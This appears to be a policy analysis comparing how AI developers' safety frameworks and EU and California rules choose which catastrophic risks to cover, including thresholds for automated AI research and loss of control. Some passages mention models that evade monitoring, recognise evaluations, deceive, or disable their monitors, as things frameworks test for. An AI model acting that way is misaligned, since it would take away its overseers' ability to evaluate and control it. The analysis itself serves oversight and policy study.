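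The disadvantage is that listing a risk now commits Anthropic to less. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier policy already let Anthropic reduce its safeguards if competitors did not adopt equivalent ones. But that policy set a demanding standard by default, whereas the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They criticised the change at first, but came to think it was better than leaving promises in the policy that the company would not honour. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and thought it could have promised more regardless of what competitors did, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety work.

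The argument for candour is persuasive for safeguards that no company can yet provide, but less so for those that are merely costly. As an example of the first kind, Anthropic cites RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states and which RAND judges is not currently possible. The table does not separate the two kinds, so a reader can't tell which recommendations Anthropic is unable to follow alone and which it is unwilling to follow.

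### A threshold met by forecast

The automated research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic introduced it in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, merged it in 3.0, clarified it in 3.1 and revised it again in 3.4, in less than two years. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

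"Dramatic" means twice the normal pace. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold increase in effective scale. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when one year brings about that much. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since other inputs may limit progress.

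The pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate, but AI tools restore the earlier rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but no faster than before, and it could simply continue at that steady pace. Anthropic explained in July that it would not count this case, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

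This choice fits the reason for listing automated research, which is that other threats might arrive too quickly to manage. It also means AI systems could do much of a company's research without the company crossing the threshold. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible, but has not added one since removing AI R&D-4.

By the summer of 2026, the measured acceleration was close to the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put it at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

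On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

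Acting on a forecast makes sense for this danger because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders have little information with which to check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or include how much acceleration Anthropic expects. METR also said that redactions prevented it from sharing some of the company's forecasts.

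Anthropic's plan for this threshold does not include a pause. Some of the plan was already under way. The company had launched its special security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October Anthropic completed its goal of matching or beating outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks, at least for the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The promises to delay probably did not apply either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to obtain.

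The company delayed its next model anyway. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training began. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly stated that Anthropic may pause in cases its commitments do not cover. The delay shows the company is willing to use that freedom, but competitors and the public could not have relied on it to do so in advance.

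Williams and Freund argued in the spring that a company which blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". For automated research, this legislation would place a legal limit on every developer, whereas Anthropic's policy makes a recommendation.

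## Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the other signatories

Of the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Meta publishes explicit tests that a risk must pass before its framework covers it. Microsoft and Amazon each describe their scope in a few sentences that could exclude some risks. xAI now takes its list of risks from European rules.

### Meta's outcome-first method

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from 7 April 2026, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In each domain, Meta first names a catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, then looks for threat scenarios, the chains of events that could be enough to cause that outcome. For each scenario, it identifies the "enabling capabilities" a model would need and designs tests for them.

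For example, one outcome is that skilled groups obtain biological or chemical weapons as dangerous as the worst known agents. In one scenario, a well-resourced group modifies a weaker agent to make it as dangerous as those agents. The enabling capabilities are doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialty and the ability to use biological design software.

Meta starts with outcomes because they change less than the abilities of any particular model. Google DeepMind also works back from harm, but it picks a domain first. Meta applies its tests to outcomes rather than domains, so an outcome can fail even if its domain stays on the list.

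Meta covers an outcome only if it passes four tests. These closely match OpenAI's, except that Meta gives no figures for severity and has no separate test for measurability. Meta says it may remove outcomes that no longer pass. It also acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail the tests because they are gradual or partly repairable, and it leaves those to its other safety processes.

Yet one of Meta's cyber outcomes is large-scale fraud, including "pig butchering", in which criminals slowly win a victim's trust before taking their money. Meta describes AI systems that run tens of thousands of fake accounts and move the proceeds past controls on money laundering. On the most natural reading, fraud fails the last of Meta's tests for the same reason it fails OpenAI's, and Meta doesn't explain why fraud passes. Meta also sets the threshold at "significant financial loss", which seems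 much lower than the "devastating" harm its tests require.

Meta may take fraud more seriously because scammers use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to find victims. Because both companies published their tests, readers can see that the two reached different answers about fraud using nearly the same tests, but not which answer is right.

Meta's method works differently for loss of control. The two outcomes it considers are that developers can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment and that they can no longer monitor it in operation, neither of which is itself a harm to people. Meta found that many routes to catastrophe include a failure of this kind. It thinks many of the catastrophes are impossible to foresee, so it doesn't try to list them and assumes that serious harm would eventually follow.

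This assumption replaces the causal pathway that Meta's "plausible" test requires. The shortcut is sensible, since a company that insisted on specifying the eventual disaster might have nothing to test. It also resembles the "tripwires" in OpenAI's 2023 beta framework.

Meta classes two further risks as "emerging": nuclear and radiological weapons, and physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones or running a water treatment plant. It sets no thresholds for these risks because, it says, its methods for evaluating them are too immature. Measurability therefore determines which risks get thresholds, even though it is not one of Meta's four tests.

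Meta has already sketched a first evaluation for physical autonomy, which might ask a model to fly a simulated drone through a house and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model fails at simple tasks like this, Meta may conclude that the model could not do them in the real world either. None of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 had a similar domain. Meta includes manipulation in neither of its groups and gives no specific reason for leaving it out.

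### What changed between Llama and Muse

Meta published the first version of its framework on 3 February 2025, when it was still developing its Llama models. It released version 2 the day before introducing Muse Spark, which replaced Llama 4 Maverick, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta evaluated Muse Spark under the new framework before and after adding safeguards. The series had reached Muse Spark 1.3 by September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

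The most important change is in how much a model must contribute to a threat scenario. In the 2025 version, the test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that it was an essential controlling factor. In Version 2, the test is mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it was a material factor. If two companies' models can both coach a novice through making a weapon, neither is essential, because the novice could use the other, but both contribute substantially. The new wording therefore covers dangerous models that the old wording could exclude.

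Meta also softened the prescribed responses. At the High threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and at Critical, "Stop" became "Develop with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the change in wording, because under the 2025 text Meta would already stop only if it could not mitigate a critical risk. Meta described the update as "more rigorous", which is fair for its scope and new reporting duties but less so for its responses.

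In version 2, Meta added loss of control and the two emerging risks. It also extended its Critical threshold to cover models that introduce new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's objection that companies prepare only for dangers they can name, but the extension applies only to models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario Meta has already named.

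The choice of domains now also affects which models the framework covers. A model counts as "frontier" if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or if it is likely to be unusually capable in one of the three domains. A model trained with less computation that is exceptional only at manipulating people might meet neither condition.

### xAI and its benchmarks

xAI (2025) began with a draft in February that had only two categories, malicious use and loss of control, and applied only to future models. It planned to publish an update within three months. xAI (2025) released the revised framework on 20 August, six months later, with the same two categories.

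Because these categories were so broad, what the framework covered depended heavily on its benchmarks. For loss of control, xAI's acceptance criterion was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

The objection is convincing, because a model could answer most of the benchmark's questions honestly and still disable its monitors when it had the chance. xAI had therefore listed loss of control as a risk but set a threshold only for dishonesty. It planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

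The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found a similar problem with xAI's listed safeguards, which did not correspond to the company's threshold. xAI's framework put biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons in one category, but the institute found that Grok 4, then xAI's latest model, had dedicated filters for the first two and relied on system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for the other two.

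Meta also uses MASK, and its example criteria for loss of control include a score of at least 40 per cent. If this score is the share of answers in which the model does not lie, Meta would tolerate more dishonesty than xAI did. But Meta relies less on this one benchmark, because it also tests whether a model can evade monitoring, recognise evaluations and automate research.

At the end of 2025, xAI (2025) renamed its framework and wrote it to comply with California's new law, but kept the two categories. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has four domains:

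- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- offensive cybersecurity
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

xAI no longer names benchmarks or numerical thresholds when it describes these domains. It promises instead to use effective benchmarks available at the time of evaluation. This lets it replace a poor test like MASK, but outsiders can no longer see what "loss of control" means in practice.

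xAI still approaches loss of control mainly through what it can measure. It considers the exact scenarios speculative and points out that many of them assume a model that can hack, which it already tests for as a misuse risk. It also measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of these tests would necessarily show that a model could automate AI research, which is not among xAI's domains.

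xAI names manipulation as one of the four domains it assesses, but it describes its approach only for the other three. It does not say what kind of model would raise concerns about manipulation.

xAI attributes the four domains to "early analysis", with a footnote that credits the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It says it will continue to check whether emerging risks meet its "significance and severity thresholds", but it doesn't state those thresholds. The test could exclude a risk, but no outsider can apply it.

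### Amazon: one threshold per domain

Amazon published its framework in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year, but appears not to have released a new version. The framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon told the OECD in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it uses its own framework to classify the risks of its Nova models.

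Amazon limits its framework to severe risks that are "unique to frontier AI models" as they grow in size and capability, and that need specialised tests and safeguards. It presumably means that the additional danger is unique, because people built weapons and attacked computers long before frontier AI, and a literal reading would exclude most of Amazon's own list. This is close to OpenAI's requirement that a harm be net new. The criterion could exclude a risk, but Amazon does not discuss any that it considered and rejected.

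Each domain has a single threshold, so the coverage is narrower than the list suggests. For CBRN weapons, a model meets the threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. A model that could only help experts design new pathogens would not meet it. Microsoft, Meta and the three developers discussed earlier also plan for expert users.

Amazon measures a model's contribution against "other publicly available research or tools". This baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model, unlike the 2021 baseline OpenAI gives as an example.

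Amazon's framework covers automated AI research because it could speed up the development of models that pose other severe risks, especially from weapons and cyber attacks. But Amazon's main commitment is not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and METR does not list Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development. A deployment commitment is a weak match for this risk, because a model that automates AI research could speed up the creation of more dangerous models inside Amazon without being deployed.

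### Microsoft: national security and public safety

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), Microsoft tracks five capabilities, which it calls CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has a separate legal document with the same name.

Microsoft's framework covers only capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft leaves more speculative dangers to research. The framework also leaves out harms that depend heavily on culture, local law or how customers use a model, as bias usually would. Microsoft handles those through its general AI governance programme.

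Microsoft's criteria could therefore exclude a risk because it is too distant, too small or too dependent on context. Microsoft assesses both the severity and the likelihood of each new risk it identifies, whereas OpenAI's "plausible" test has no minimum probability. But Microsoft gives no figures for either, so an outsider can argue that a risk belongs on the list but can't show that it does.

The criteria also do not explain Microsoft's latest additions, loss of control and manipulation. The company's change log describes the 2026 update that added them as following new rules in the EU, New York and California. Microsoft has written thresholds for the other three capabilities but is still studying how to evaluate these two and what level of risk to accept. It calls all five "tracked", whereas in OpenAI's framework every Tracked Category has thresholds.

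Microsoft's screening process could also miss persuasion risks. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, mathematics, planning and software engineering, and only models with frontier-level results go on to a deeper assessment. None of these benchmarks directly measures persuasion, so a model with average mathematical ability that was exceptionally good at manipulating people might never receive one. Microsoft says it intends to test for the tracked capabilities more directly as evaluations improve.

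### Smaller and more specialised developers

G42 and the coding-model developer Magic use the same basic method as the larger developers. METR's December 2025 comparison shows that both describe levels of ability that would require stronger protections. G42 calls the two domains it covers an initial list. Its biological threshold covers both helping someone with only introductory experience in biology and designing much more damaging weapons.

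Magic says its current understanding suggests "at least four threat models": cyber attack, AI research, autonomous replication, and "potentially" help with biological weapons. The order suits a company that makes coding tools, since a strong coding model is likely to become good at hacking and AI research before biology. Magic calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models.

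METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere. Naver, a South Korean internet company, divides risk into loss of control and misuse, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. xAI originally divided risk in a similar way, and in both frameworks it is unclear what falls under each heading.

NVIDIA rates a model's risk by its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so the same model can fall into a different risk category when NVIDIA uses it differently. NVIDIA's list of risks includes cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, large-scale unlawful discrimination, and persuasion and manipulation.

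This approach suits everyday harms better than a capability threshold does. Even a simple model can cause discrimination if an employer uses it to screen thousands of job applicants, so a company that tests only for dangerous abilities would miss the problem. Cohere follows similar reasoning in focusing on everyday harms, which also include insecure code, because it sells models for particular business uses. The drawback is that neither framework specifies an ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger protections.

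In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul deadline was the French summit of February 2025, so some signatories were many months late.

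### Why the lists look alike

Most of these frameworks cover biological weapons and cyber attacks, and many cover AI research automation. The companies might have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, drafted their policies with the same organisations, or copied each other.

Some evidence is shared, particularly on biology. METR notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND have all assessed whether models help people make biological weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers similar dangers. It assesses models in seven areas, including cyber attack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and uncontrolled AI research. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laboratory could have read the companies' frameworks before choosing its areas.

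Amazon and Microsoft include nuclear weapons in a single CBRN threshold, although the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon are very different from those to growing a pathogen. Meta treats nuclear weapons separately, arguing that an attacker mainly lacks materials, not expertise. All three companies have access to much the same public information, so shared evidence does not explain their choices well. "CBRN" is a standard phrase in security policy, and companies that adopt it may include nuclear weapons without having studied them separately.

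The main body for shared drafting is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon cites the Forum's paper on types of safety evaluation when it explains how to measure a model's contribution to an attack. Microsoft says it contributes to the Forum's reports and learns from them, and it cites one on risk taxonomy and thresholds. These citations show that the Forum has influenced how its members describe and test risks, but not that it chose the risk domains they cover. Magic and G42 reached overlapping lists without belonging to the Forum.

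METR is another common influence. Amazon thanks it for feedback on its framework, and METR (2025) has released a model framework into the public domain, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on METR's own survey of existing policies. A company that adopted it would inherit a list of risks that regulators and competitors had already shaped. METR also observed in March 2025 that the nine newer policies shared the components of the first three, as one would expect if later companies used the early documents as models.

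The texts provide stronger evidence of copying. Like OpenAI's 2023 beta, Microsoft's framework rates each risk low, medium, high or critical and allows deployment only if the rating is low or medium after safeguards. Their biological thresholds are also very similar. In both, a model reaches critical if it helps an expert create a "highly dangerous" new threat or makes a known one accessible to people with little skill. OpenAI removed the part about unskilled people in April 2025, but Microsoft kept it in its 2026 version.

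xAI's explanation of its domains likewise resembles the "early research" passage in the framework that Google DeepMind had published two months before. xAI wrote that "early analysis" had identified the domains where "significant or severe outcomes are most likely to emerge". OpenAI has openly acknowledged that Meta's framework informed its five tests. Similar wording does not prove that a company failed to think about the risks, but it means that twelve similar lists are not twelve independent judgements.

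Shared evidence gives companies a good reason to include biological weapons and cyber attack, and copying probably explains much of the similar wording in their thresholds. Neither explains why Microsoft and xAI both added manipulation in 2026. In their documents, both companies connect the addition to new legal rules.

### Coverage by developer

In the table, "full" means the framework describes a threshold for the risk. "Research" means the developer is studying the risk or calls it emerging, but gives no threshold. "Listed" means the developer names the risk but gives no capability threshold for it. The last five rows follow METR's December 2025 comparison, so they may miss later changes. The table leaves out separate legal documents, such as the one in which OpenAI sets risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

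| Developer and version | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | Cyber | AI research automation | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Full | Research | Full | Full | Research | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full (a lower-level TCL) | Full |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Full | Absent | Absent | Full | Full | Absent |
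| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Full | Research | Full | Full (within loss of control) | Full | Absent |
| xAI, June 2026 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Full | Full | Full | Full (within autonomy) | Full for autonomy, research for loss of control | Research |
| G42, as of December 2025 | Full (biological only) | Absent | Full | Absent | Absent | Absent |
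| Magic, as of December 2025 | Full (biological only) | Absent | Full | Full | Full | Absent |
| Naver, as of December 2025 | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Listed | Absent |
| NVIDIA, as of December 2025 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Absent | Absent | Listed |
| Cohere, as of December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent |

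## Risk lists set by law and the companies' second documents

Rules in the European Union and California now specify some of the risks that developers' published policies cover, including a few that the companies' own criteria would leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document to address these rules and kept their original frameworks, while Google DeepMind kept a single framework.

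### The European list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Following it helps a company show compliance but does not prove it conclusively. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

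The Code specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
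- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must always assess these four risks. They must also look for others by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then deciding which are systemic. The Code's examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security and concentration of power, most of which the companies' own frameworks leave out.

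To make that decision, the company analyses each risk's characteristics, three of which the Code calls "essential". The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model.

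Six other characteristics are only "contributing". A risk has them if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the number of people the model reaches
- can materialise quickly
- can set off other risks
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm

The Code does not specify how many of the six considerations a risk must meet. It also doesn't explain why each of the four specified risks was chosen, saying only that the list reflects these considerations and international approaches. The list includes manipulation, for which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all lacked a threshold when the Code appeared in July 2025, so the drafters did not simply copy the leading developers. But readers cannot check the drafters' reasoning on manipulation, just as they cannot check OpenAI's reasoning on its Tracked Categories.

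### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A large developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

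Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
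- evades the control of its developer or user

The requirement about human oversight also applies to the crimes in the second item, which narrows that item. If a criminal group closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The EU Code would cover it, because the Code counts help that a model gives to human attackers. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation or automated AI research, although a model that escaped control while doing research could meet the definition.

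Legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

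The law also drew on the companies' own frameworks. In its findings, the legislature described these voluntary frameworks as "an industry best practice", but considered the developers' reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI write that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The overlap between a company's list and California's is therefore not independent confirmation that the company chose well.

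### How the legal tests compare with OpenAI's

| OpenAI's test | EU Code, for risks beyond the specified four | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The risk could stem from the model | The risk is foreseeable and material |
| Measurable | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Severe | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figures | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
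| Net new | Specific to capabilities at the frontier | Excludes information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Speed and irreversibility add weight, but neither is essential | No such test, but the harm must come from a single incident |

OpenAI's tests and the Code differ most in the last row of the table. A slow and repairable harm fails OpenAI's test but can still be systemic under the Code, even though it lacks two of the six contributing characteristics.

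The Code also sets a lower standard for irreversibility. OpenAI requires that a harm have no feasible remedy, while the Code requires only that repair would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time". A harm that governments could undo over twenty years at enormous cost would meet the Code's standard but might not meet OpenAI's.

Whether the large-scale fraud imagined earlier would be covered depends on the test. It probably fails OpenAI's last test because the losses are gradual and partly repairable. The Code would not exclude it on those grounds, and explicitly lists economic security among the things companies should consider. But if criminals could run the same scheme with older, cheaper models, the risk might not be "specific" to frontier capabilities, which the Code treats as essential. This problem would not arise under OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. California's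 law might exclude the fraud because it consists of many separate crimes, most of them directed by people.

As models improve, dangerous abilities that were once rare become common. If companies read the Code's frontier requirement literally, the risks from these abilities may no longer meet it, because they are no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though more people can now cause the harm. The fixed list limits this problem because companies have to assess its four risks anyway.

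The Code and OpenAI also treat missing evidence differently. OpenAI leaves a capability off its tracked list if nobody can yet measure it well. The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, invoke the precautionary principle "particularly" for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with scientific data. They also call for companies to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. A company following this approach would need a better reason to leave out a risk than that the tests for it are weak.

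### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. Its four risk categories are the same as the Code's, namely cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI took most of its descriptions of cyber and CBRN risks from the Code almost word for word. Its description of loss of control combines the Code's language about shutting down a model with California's list of crimes.

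OpenAI takes its threshold for severe harm from California's SB 53. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI does not mention, but OpenAI gives these figures as examples of severe harm, so they do not exclude injuries.

The Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the threshold is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for damage. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore be severe under OpenAI's other document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

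The lower bar for harm has changed the thresholds less than one might expect. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm but lets each developer decide which model capabilities could lead to it. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two risk tiers in OpenAI's legal document closely match the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Using similar thresholds is defensible because a model that helps novices make known weapons could contribute to a smaller or larger attack. But a legal definition can therefore broaden the harms on a company's list without making the company act earlier.

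The additional categories also have weaker thresholds than the original ones. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. It calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, which it already tracks.

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as its foundation, keeps its three Tracked Categories and applies whether or not a model meets the laws' computation thresholds. The two documents are also updated differently. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and helps decide which are needed. Changes in law are one reason for a review. OpenAI does not say that the five tests help decide what that document covers.

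### Anthropic's second document and Google's single one

Anthropic described its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Like OpenAI's legal document, it has a tiered system for evaluating models. Anthropic's announcement does not mention manipulation, although the company said it would also use the framework to meet other regulatory requirements.

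Anthropic may have dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later partly because the compliance framework already covered them. That would not explain why Anthropic considers them less important than the four dangers it kept.

The next table compares the two laws with both companies' documents. Anthropic's compliance framework appears as the company described it in December 2025.

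| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, legal document | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, legal document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Research | Named, without its own tier | No | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Tracked | Yes | No | Yes |
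| Loss of control or sabotage | Yes | Yes | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Within loss of control | No | Tracked | Within loss of control | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | No | Named, without tiers | No | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind revised its existing framework instead of publishing a separate compliance framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher "tentatively" welcomed this and thought version 3.1 made it easier to see how the company implements some of its legal obligations. Microsoft and xAI also revised their existing frameworks to reflect new laws.

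### Whether a company needs two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI defend the separation in similar ways. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, instead of addressing "every obligation we face". It also wants to be free to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may need definitions that a statute does not use.

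The argument about focus is reasonable, because a policy that treats an accident with 51 victims and a pandemic as the same kind of event may draw attention away from the pandemic. Companies can also experiment more freely in a voluntary policy. If every promise were legally enforceable, a company's cautious lawyers might remove the ones it was least sure of keeping.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary policies go beyond the law in some of their responses and thresholds, but both leave out risks that the laws include. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, and Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in fields such as energy and robotics, neither of which SB 53 requires.

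GovAI researchers had argued in an earlier post that the separation was unnecessary, and the researcher repeated this view when reviewing Google's framework. The wording of SB 53 supports it. The law lets developers set their own thresholds, explicitly allows several tiers, and doesn't prevent developers from promising more than it requires. A single framework could have a lower tier for harms that meet the legal definition and a higher one for the disasters the company worries about most. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but not severe harm, show that this structure is possible.

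The practical consequences may be more serious than "not necessary" suggests. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework". OpenAI has said that this is the Frontier Governance Framework, so the duty does not appear to extend to the promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the promise to halt development. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls its foundation, may therefore be harder to enforce than the document it wrote for regulators. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover some claims in a voluntary policy. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily misled anyone.

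The same problem arises when a company revises its list. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its compliance framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic would have to justify removing nuclear weapons from its compliance framework, but this duty seems not to cover its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could remove them from that policy without giving a reason.

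A single document would not guarantee a good explanation either. Google DeepMind, for example, merged misalignment and AI research without explaining why. The merger may not have been a "material" change under SB 53, and the law does not specify how detailed a justification has to be.

### What two lists imply about the criteria

OpenAI's five tests determine which capabilities it places in its most demanding programme, but its second list shows that it also makes public commitments about risks that fail them. This is a reasonable use of the tests, since a company can accept a legal duty to assess a risk and still believe that other risks deserve more of its attention. But it weakens any claim that a risk which fails the tests is unsuitable for a safety framework, because OpenAI has named such a risk, given it an exploratory description and promised to keep working on it.

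OpenAI's coverage of manipulation also depends on someone else's judgement. The EU Code requires it, but SB 53 does not. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years. If a future review removed manipulation, OpenAI's five tests would give the company no reason to keep covering it. Biological weapons would stay on OpenAI's list even without a law, because they pass the company's own tests.

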